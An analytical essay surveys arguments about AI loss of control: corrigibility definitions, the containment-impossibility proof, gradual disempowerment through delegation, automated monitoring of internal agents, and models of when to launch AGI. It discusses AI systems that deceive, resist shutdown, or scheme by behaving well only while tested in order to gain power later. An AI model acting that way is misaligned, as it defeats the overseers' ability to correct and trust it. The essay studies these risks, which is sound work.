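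*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) takes a more general approach by defining mathematically what it would mean for a machine to follow shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the person who gives them. It proves that a machine that met this definition would avoid harming its user, so a machine can be both highly capable and open to correction. The definition does not provide a way to train such a machine, and developers who try will have trouble telling whether they have succeeded, because a machine that accepts correction and one that is waiting for a better opportunity to resist it may behave the same way during training.

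Aguirre says that AI systems already show deception and resistance to shutdown. This is good evidence that training can produce such behaviour when nobody wants it, but it doesn't establish that developers can't train the behaviour out or that it will grow as systems become more capable.

A capable machine might avoid building a stronger one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) considers a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could make more of them with a more powerful machine's help. If the second machine accumulates power, it will keep every resource it gets and leave none for paperclips. The first machine therefore faces the same control problem as its human makers and will not switch the second one on, which would interrupt Good's intelligence explosion. But if the first machine could reliably pass on its goals to the second, it would have no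 reason to hold back. The same reasoning has also not stopped some people from building machines that they expect to overpower them.

### The argument from impossibility

These arguments make losing control look more or less likely, depending on how people build the machine. In 2021 the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published an attempt at something stronger, a mathematical proof, under the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They asked whether a program could examine any other program and decide whether running it would harm people. They proved that no such program can exist, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. The proof goes as follows:

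1. Suppose someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, Harm always gives a correct answer to whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and ask whether *T* ever stops. Running it may not settle the matter, because a program that has been running for a year might stop tomorrow or never.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off so that *T* cannot affect anything outside, and does something harmful if *T* stops.
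4. If *T* stops, the new program harms people. If *T* runs for ever, the new program never reaches its harmful part.
5. Give the new program to Harm, without running it. Harm's answer reveals whether *T* stops.

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. To paraphrase his argument, suppose a program called Stop could always tell whether another program stops. We could then write a program called Contrary that reads a program's text and uses Stop to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Stop predicts that it will stop, and stops if Stop predicts that it will run for ever. Stop is wrong either way, so neither Stop nor Harm can exist.

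The proof is sound, but it has much less to do with superintelligence than its title suggests, because none of its steps depends on how clever *T* is. The same reasoning shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever print the letter "a", even though programmers know that many particular programs never will.

People can also prove that a particular program is safe in some respect without knowing everything it will do. Suppose one part of an insulin pump's software calculates the dose by a method nobody understands, and a second part delivers one dose a day and reduces any dose above ten units to ten. An engineer who can read the second part can prove that the software never orders more than ten units a day, without knowing how the first part chooses a dose or whether it ever finishes its calculation.

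No method can decide whether every mathematical statement is true, but the proof checker Lean can check any proof that somebody writes for it. People could likewise require developers to supply a proof of safety with each program, and refuse to run programs without one. They would turn away some harmless programs, but they wouldn't need a general method for deciding whether any given program is harmful.

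*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who think people need provably safe AI to avoid losing control. Aguirre accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities and practices.

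The practical obstacles are more serious than the halting problem. The engineer has proved that the pump's software obeys its ten-unit limit, but ten units of insulin could still kill a patient who needed none. Nobody can define "does not harm people" precisely enough to prove it, and the same is true of a drug's safety. Today's models are also enormous collections of numbers produced by training, and nobody designs them to make proofs easy. A simple outer layer like the pump's can limit what a model does, but only if people know which limits matter and the model cannot get around the layer.

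*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects arguments from several fields for the view that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One is the paradox that a perfectly obedient machine can't carry out an order to disobey, whatever it does. This rules out a machine that obeys every conceivable order, but a machine can be under control without obeying contradictory orders, just as a lift is under control even though it can't go up and down at the same time.

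*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yampolskiy. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even though the system keeps changing itself and formal verification never gives complete certainty. He also argues that humanity would get no second chance after a failure, whereas companies can recover from a security breach.

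Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, but the size of the risk still matters. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. At one in ten thousand a year, the chance of getting through rises to 99 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year as people learn, the chance of avoiding disaster for ever is about 98 per cent. Yampolskiy would reply that the risk is more likely to rise because the machines keep improving, but that is a forecast, which theorems about programs cannot prove or disprove.

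Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people are overstating the risks of catastrophe. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

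### Intelligence and power

An intelligent machine still needs some way to act on its decisions. This point is central to the case that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make against the idea of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and under the influence of people and institutions. They accept that AI will be transformative but deny that it will act as an independent force that decides its own future.

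They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors before technology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. If people became so powerful without becoming biologically cleverer, ranking minds by intelligence is a poor guide to who will control whom. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that takes the danger seriously, also questions whether intelligence best explains the control humans have over other species. It adds that humans will be able to control much of how they build and empower new agents, whereas chimpanzees had no such influence over the development of humans.

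Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can build very capable machines and still withhold power from them. A machine that designs medicines doesn't need access to a bank account or a laboratory. They recommend monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each program only the access its task requires, all of which engineers already use on other dangerous systems. They expect supervising AI to make up more and more of human work, much as industrial workers moved from manual labour to operating machines. Limiting access answers much of the argument from speed, because supervisors who control what a machine can reach don't have to think as fast as it does.

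They also expect people to notice bad goals before giving a machine much power, because a machine has to do small tasks well before anyone trusts it with large ones. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then stop using it, so it would never get to run a factory, let alone turn the world into paperclips.

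Tests on small tasks catch machines that are brilliant but lack the common sense to behave well. They may not catch a machine that behaves well only while it is being tested, such as Cotra's schemer, which has enough common sense to do small tasks well for years if that would get it control of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the world limits how good any person or AI can become at some tasks. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election. The prediction about persuasion is more likely to be wrong, because developers can measure how often a model changes people's minds and train it to do better.

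Intelligence could still bring power if it makes a system much more persuasive than people. The LessWrong post *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination would be able to take control of crucial resources and institutions. People who started with nothing have sometimes gained power by these means. Carlsmith's report adds that AI systems could form groups and invent their own technology. Humans took thousands of years to build up the knowledge and organisation that give them power, but a machine could read most of that knowledge and work with thousands of copies of itself.

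Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor have identified a gap in the argument that control must fail. A new machine starts with only the access people give it. Anyone who claims it will overpower them has to explain how it would gain the further access it needs, and its intelligence alone is not an explanation. The machine could steal access, persuade someone to grant it, or receive it from people who expect to benefit.

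AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many of their decisions. A driver with a navigation app, for example, still decides where to go. But the app is superior only at one narrow task, and the driver gives it no authority over anything else. The owner of a general agent would want it to negotiate contracts, move money and hire people. Without that authority, the agent would be much easier to control, but it could do far less of the work its owner bought it for.

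## How control could pass to machines through delegation

If a business owner gives a general AI agent the authority to negotiate contracts, move money and hire people, and it acts as he would want, he has not yet lost control, because he can still read its reports, overrule it and take the authority back. But if nearly every business owner, government official and military commander does the same, people as a whole may lose control over events even though no machine has disobeyed.

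AI Impacts sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions, at least where competence matters.
3. AI systems also take some decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are skilled enough to manipulate the situation.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
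5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human values.

Manipulation would speed up the process, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because people could willingly hand over enough decisions. The machines may not need better judgement, as AI Impacts notes that a similar argument applies if they are merely cheaper or faster. For example, an insurer might let a machine settle claims slightly worse than its staff do if processing each claim then cost pennies.

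The weak point is the step from machines making "most decisions" to machines having "control". A self-driving car makes thousands of decisions on the way to the airport, but its passenger decides where to go. Showing that people would lose control requires explaining why machines would also come to make the few large decisions.

### A firm that serves nobody's goals

In 2014 Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes in support of the argument, expected human-level machine intelligence to have three main effects. Economic growth would speed up, probably at least tenfold. Wages would fall very far, because machines would do nearly all productive work. Human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future. He thought the first two effects were fairly likely and, on balance, good for people, who could stay rich by owning machines. He considered the loss of human influence more speculative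 and easier to prevent, but thought it mattered most in the long run.

Christiano expected humanity, if it survives, to get roughly the world it wants, because almost nothing else that shapes the world has goals. Earthquakes and asteroids, for example, have none. He considered organisations a weak exception. He wrote that it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30 per cent of the world's resources in pursuit of a corporate mission that no human cared about. This doesn't happen today because PepsiCo consists of people who are legally obliged to serve the interests of other people.

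A company run by machines would lack the first of these protections. A founder might leave her shares to a trust managed by machines, with the instruction to make the company grow. The machines would keep obeying her after her death. The company would sell people things they want and reinvest the profit, so its customers would have no complaint, but no living person would want the growth for any purpose.

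Christiano also doubted that people could supervise so large an economy. He imagined 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion office workers. Even if everyone on Earth spent eight hours a day on it, each worker would get about 29 seconds of attention a day. With 70 trillion workers, each would get about 3 seconds. He concluded that machines left to act on their own would outnumber and outperform those that people managed closely.

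One person doesn't have time to watch every machine, but large organisations already manage without that kind of supervision. A person responsible for a thousand machines could spend 48 minutes of an eight-hour day with each of ten deputy machines, each of which runs ten others, each of which runs ten more. Going from a thousand machines to ten thousand adds only one layer. But the person at the top then learns only what the deputies pass on. A minister also depends on her officials, but journalists and rival experts can tell her what they leave out, whereas this person's outside sources may all be machines too.

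Anthropic has described a similar ratio for its own industry. In its scenario, as reported by The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the upper end, each person answers for the work of a thousand, as in Christiano's example. Human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company has a reason to do less of it.

Christiano did not expect people to resist much. He suspected that most don't much care whether resources belong to agents who share their long-term values. Machines could also argue persuasively that they deserve moral standing, and a tolerant society might hesitate to take anything away from them. He still thought regulation could prevent the outcome, with a smaller loss of welfare than preventing rapid growth or the fall in wages would involve.

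### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought, which gives people a partial veto over them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, though people overlook it because they have never seen a society that didn't depend on human work and thought. They argue that if machines replace human work, deliberate steering will weaken too, because a boycott, for example, needs customers with money.

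In the economy, the two reasons are closely connected. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of United States output, and payments for labour have made up close to 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay because some other firm needs their work. If machines do the work, people no longer earn that money through wages. They might live well on dividends or government payments while a growing share of the economy consisted of machine-run companies building data centres for one another. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The usual economic statistics would still look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

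Workers might get little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, automation raises wages at first, but wages then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising pay would therefore be weak evidence that people will still be needed in ten years.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their people's taxes, work and military service. They compare these with rentier states, which depend largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that collects little tax from its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It might also have machine police that never refuse an order, whereas even an oil-rich dictator has to worry that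 his police will refuse.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman use oil money to provide extensive public services. Their citizens lack a say in government, which makes these countries better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so its example doesn't show what a government would do if it needed neither their taxes nor their work.

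The paper's remedy is for governments to tax the use of AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The tax could pay for a good deal of welfare, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, which is what weakens its need for citizens in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution protects people from the economy by making them depend on a state that is coming to need them less.

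Culture is harder to assess, because it shapes the standards by which people would judge whether it is getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as things that spread from person to person and compete. Until now, the harm an ideology could do has been limited, because one that destroys its followers runs out of people to pass it on. If machines can write, recommend and repeat ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

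*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for the process, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites recommendation algorithms on social media as evidence that the process has begun. Those algorithms affect what people see, but researchers still dispute how much they have changed elections.

Control could start to pass to machines even if they don't replace writers or analysts outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's reporters let an AI choose their stories and soften or sharpen their opinions, and the paper outsells one whose reporters do both themselves. Every article still has a human name on it, but more people read the paper that expresses its reporters' values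 less faithfully.

### How far delegation has gone

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (February 2025) reported that Anthropic classed 43 per cent of the use of its AI model, Claude, as automation, in which the AI performs a task directly, and 57 per cent as augmentation, in which it works with a person. The figures covered everyone's requests, including trivial ones, and more than a third of the requests concerned computing and mathematics.

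Anthropic has since published an index of AI involvement in its own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. Work counts as led by the AI at AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require the AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

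Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and has acknowledged that its own models did the rating. Someone outside the company might have drawn the line between "collaborates" and "leads" differently. The rise since February is too large to come from a slight difference in where the line falls, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks by themselves. They succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so agents still fail or need help on most tasks of that length. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents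 are not yet reliable enough to take over whole projects, but they soon would be if success rates kept rising at this speed.

METR, an outside group, checked some of Anthropic's claims and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, though it saw signs that this could soon change. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

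Delegation outside the laboratories is harder to measure. A firm can use an agent to sort invoices without letting it decide anything important, so even an exact count of the firms that use agents would not show how much authority they have handed over.

Anthropic's monitoring figures come closest to Christiano's picture. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions during the month. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people, or roughly 220 a month. The researchers who supervise these agents see much more of their work than this, but the company has already delegated most of the search for misbehaviour to automated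 systems.

These figures don't measure the things Kulveit and colleagues most want to track, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make or the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. An AI laboratory is also an unusual workplace, because the staff like the product and most of the work is software. The present evidence suggests that people have delegated many tasks but few of the decisions about their purpose.

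### Whether people would still be steering

People already own software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, such as navigation apps, without losing power, but they have done so while people still made nearly all other decisions. Kulveit and colleagues note that algorithms already make some choices in product recommendations, trading and logistics, but consider these a small part of economic life. This experience is reassuring about delegating a few more decisions, but it offers little evidence about what would happen if people handed over the last few they still made.

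People may also keep decisions from a machine because they don't trust it, just as a client may prefer an honest lawyer to a brilliant one who might be working for the other side. The second step in the argument allows for this by covering only decisions "where competence matters". Distrust could greatly limit delegation while machines are unpredictable. But it is least useful as a safeguard in the case this argument describes, because if every machine obeys year after year, people will come to trust them with good reason.

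People may want a human to make some decisions however well a machine performs. Voters choose a representative partly because she is one of them, and a defendant may feel entitled to a human judge. The law could reserve such posts for people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these officeholders would then ask machines which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what existing law means. A judge who reads the machine's draft and sometimes rejects it is still judging, but she may not know when to reject one if she has never practised without them.

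Owners have a stronger hold on control, at least in principle. If people own the machines, they also own what the machines earn, and shareholders can replace managers they dislike. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost out because they owned land when the growth was in factories. Someone who owned shares in every company would avoid that mistake, unless the fastest-growing companies had none for sale.

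The founder's trust is such a company. Suppose people own 90 per cent of the world's capital and trusts like hers own the rest. People spend part of their income, so their capital grows by 5 per cent a year, while the trusts reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent. The trusts would own half of the capital after about 47 years. These rates are invented, but any lasting difference in the trusts' favour would eventually give them half.

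Lawmakers can prevent this. English and American law long limited how many years the dead could tie up property, and a similar limit would break up the founder's trust, though several American states have dropped theirs, partly to attract trust business. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a corporation that AI runs and people own. It considers the objection that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment, and replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case and that a human owner won't be inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own whims. This is a real check on an AI whose aims differ from its owner's if the owner can tell whims from investments, but a shareholder who can't follow the accounts will probably judge the management by the dividend.

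Even if every machine obeys, the power of voters depends on whom the machines obey. Kulveit and colleagues fear a government whose machine soldiers would do whatever it ordered. But designers could build machine soldiers that refuse unlawful orders and refuse to help cancel an election. Such an army might protect voters better than a human one, since human armies have carried out many coups. Citizens would keep their power because the machines followed the constitution, even if the state no longer needed anyone's labour. This could work, but somebody has to settle the machines' instructions before the government can do without its citizens, and the people best placed to write those instructions are the ones they should restrain.

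Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, and leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, go on strike and vote for parties that promise to protect them. They may do so long before the machines arrive, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden reversals rather than the smooth decline that others expect.

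He is right that when a society drifts for decades towards something most of its members hate, they usually fight it. But his criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to prevent protests. Even if people resist, they might lose. Their chances are best while employers and governments still need them, so if they wait until the harm is obvious, it may be too late.

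Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and requiring AI output in law, institutional processes and science to be highly understandable to people. This comprehension requirement is meant to keep people able to run their own institutions, so it would make sense even if every AI result were correct. They warn that limits on AI's influence sacrifice value, and that people will try harder to get around limits that sacrifice more. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping control from passing to machines in this way.

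### Whether a future steered by machines would be worse

The argument's last step usually gets the least attention, perhaps because it sounds obvious. In November 2026 it was publicly disputed under the name "Handoverism". Critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks the company has no plan at all. He asks how anyone who builds superintelligence will avoid handing it power, and suggests that perhaps nobody should build it if the only ways to avoid this are even worse.

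Christiano was less sure that a handover would be bad. He thought machines might decide in people's interests, share their values or have other values worth having. He feared a future devoted to some uninteresting goal that people had given their machines because it was easy to specify. The founder's instruction to make her company grow is an example, because growth is much easier to specify than a good life, even though nobody would have chosen it as the purpose of civilisation.

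The way people have used power gives some support to handing control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They also describe how relative disempowerment might look to the people living through it, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Someone living under a corrupt dictatorship has hardly any influence to lose and might gain a great deal. When people say that "humanity" controls the future, they often mean a few thousand powerful people, and the rest may reasonably question whether they have benefited from that control.

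But nothing would guarantee the good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence. The farm keeps them comfortable only as long as it has a use for them. The comparison assumes that the machines want something from people or don't care about them. Dependence is much less frightening if the machines care about people as good parents care about their children, but people would have to be confident that the machines do care and would still care after many rounds of redesign.

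It also matters whether the machines are conscious. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". If machines feel nothing, a future that belonged to them would be worthless, however advanced its technology. If they have experiences and interests of their own, human control over everything might be unjust, and sharing control with them could make for a better future. Nobody knows how to tell which is true of a given machine, which is a reason to decide deliberately how much control machines should have.

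Some people value control for its own sake. A grown man whose mother chose his job, house and wife might be happier than his friends and still feel that he hadn't lived his own life. Others would prefer the happier life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that evidence alone can't decide whether people have been disempowered, because the answer also depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

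The same paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Much of the case against a handover depends on it being permanent. A country that lets machines run its economy for ten years, finds the result disappointing and takes the work back has made a serious mistake but corrected it. If it can't take the work back, every later generation has to live with the decision, including any flaw in the machines' goals that nobody noticed in the first ten years. Someone who thinks machines would probably govern well can therefore still oppose giving them control irrevocably.

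## What slower progress costs and what it buys

People could refuse to give machines irrevocable control until they understood the machines better. But while they waited, people would keep dying of diseases that the machines might have cured. How much they would lose depends partly on whether caution delays progress once or slows it permanently.

### Delays and rate restrictions

Suppose a country's economy would grow by 30 per cent a year with unrestricted machines and by 3 per cent without them. After 20 years, its output would be 190 times its starting level at the faster rate and 1.8 times at the slower one. If the country paused for a year at 3 per cent and then resumed at 30 per cent, its output after 20 years would be about 150 times its starting level, and it would always be slightly less than a year behind where it would have been without the pause. If it held growth at 3 per cent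 permanently, it would take about 178 years to reach 190 times its starting level.

A delay makes every later advance late by the same amount. Under the permanent restriction, at these growth rates, which are only illustrative, everything takes nearly nine times as long, so an advance due in year 2 arrives 16 years late and one due in year 20 arrives 158 years late.

Requiring people to understand each discovery before the machine starts on the next one slows the rate of progress, because the wait recurs with every discovery. If the machine takes one month to make a discovery and people take two more to understand it, the machine makes four discoveries a year instead of twelve. After ten years, it has made 80 fewer discoveries than it would have without the requirement.

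A looser rule, along the lines Drexler suggested, would let the machine build on its own discoveries at once but keep everyone else from using them until people understood them. Two teams of specialists could then keep up by studying alternate discoveries, and the public would get each one two months late. The rule would delay progress without limiting its rate, but it would give little protection in research on AI itself.

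### The break-even point for a year's delay

Suppose that launching AGI either succeeds and ends all deaths, or fails and kills everyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of people who die at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. For a year's delay to be worth those deaths, it has to lower the chance of failure by about 0.75 percentage points.

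More exactly, let *d* be the share of people who die during the year, *p* the chance of failure now and *q* the chance of failure a year later. Waiting saves more of the people now alive if

(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

or, rearranged,

*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*)

If the chance of failure is 20 per cent now, a one-year delay has to bring it below about 19.4 per cent to save lives overall. If the chance is near 50 per cent, a drop of less than 0.4 percentage points is enough, because about half of the people who die during the delay would have died in the failure anyway.

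The calculation changes if success or failure is only partial. If success would prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay causes half as many deaths, and the risk has to fall by only half as much to justify the delay. If failure would kill only half of humanity, removing a percentage point of risk prevents half as many expected deaths, so the risk has to fall by twice as much.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also change how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile, since most people who die in a given year are old. If success restored the old to youth, an 85-year-old who died just before it would lose as many years as anyone. But if it cured diseases without slowing ageing, she might lose ten years, while the average person would lose about forty in a failure. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of failure by about 0.2 percentage points.

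This calculation also leaves out things people care about besides deaths. If machines kept everyone alive and comfortable but permanently took all control from them, the calculation would count that as a complete success. Anyone who considers it a failure should want a longer delay. But a delay also postpones wealth, better health and any other gains besides longer lives.

### When only people now alive count

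In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out the best date to launch AGI for people already alive. He compares AGI to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if it isn't treated, and the patient could wait for a better surgeon.

He first considers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Launching increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

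(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. That result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success would give people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent.

Bostrom notes that the risk could equally be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, maximising average life expectancy would mean accepting a technology certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would surely refuse, so this goal leaves out something they care about.

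When people can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before AGI and *m*₁ after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

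| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

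Waiting is pointless if the risk doesn't fall, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast. The best delay is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. It also depends on what people value. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year raises that to 2.6 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero.

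The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.75 per cent. Most people's risk of death is concentrated in old age rather than constant from now on. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the best delay in the same case rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. But the correction shows that counting only existing people doesn't by itself justify a rush.

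Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and get its help. In one of his cases, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year for the five years before AGI. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for a few months and 25 per cent for the next year, and more slowly after that. In this case, the best pause between building AGI and releasing it is 1.3 years. If people could skip the five years before AGI, they should, and still take the same pause.

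This advice counts against a comprehension requirement, which would slow research at every stage, including those where extra time adds little safety. But the advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose himself. It also depends on whether people can contain a finished AGI while they study it, and whether they are willing to stop when they are so close to the benefits.

A fixed launch date may not be the best plan. In another version of the model, researchers test the system as they make it safer and use the results to decide when to launch. In one case, this raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years because good results arrive early.

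### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers the same choice with future people included, and estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

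Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny share of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. If humanity's future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 per cent of that time. Bostrom draws this conclusion for "standard utilitarians", who want as much total wellbeing as possible and count a life equally whenever it is lived.

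He thinks his conclusion still holds if the future is discounted slightly, but it doesn't hold if the discount is large. If the value of the future shrinks by 1 per cent for every year it starts late, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year.

Other dangers also reduce how long it is worth waiting. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the dangers humanity faces while it waits, such as nuclear war. As Bostrom summarises the result, humanity should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the rate of background risk. If the background dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth about ten years' delay, not ten million. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for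 humanity to take.

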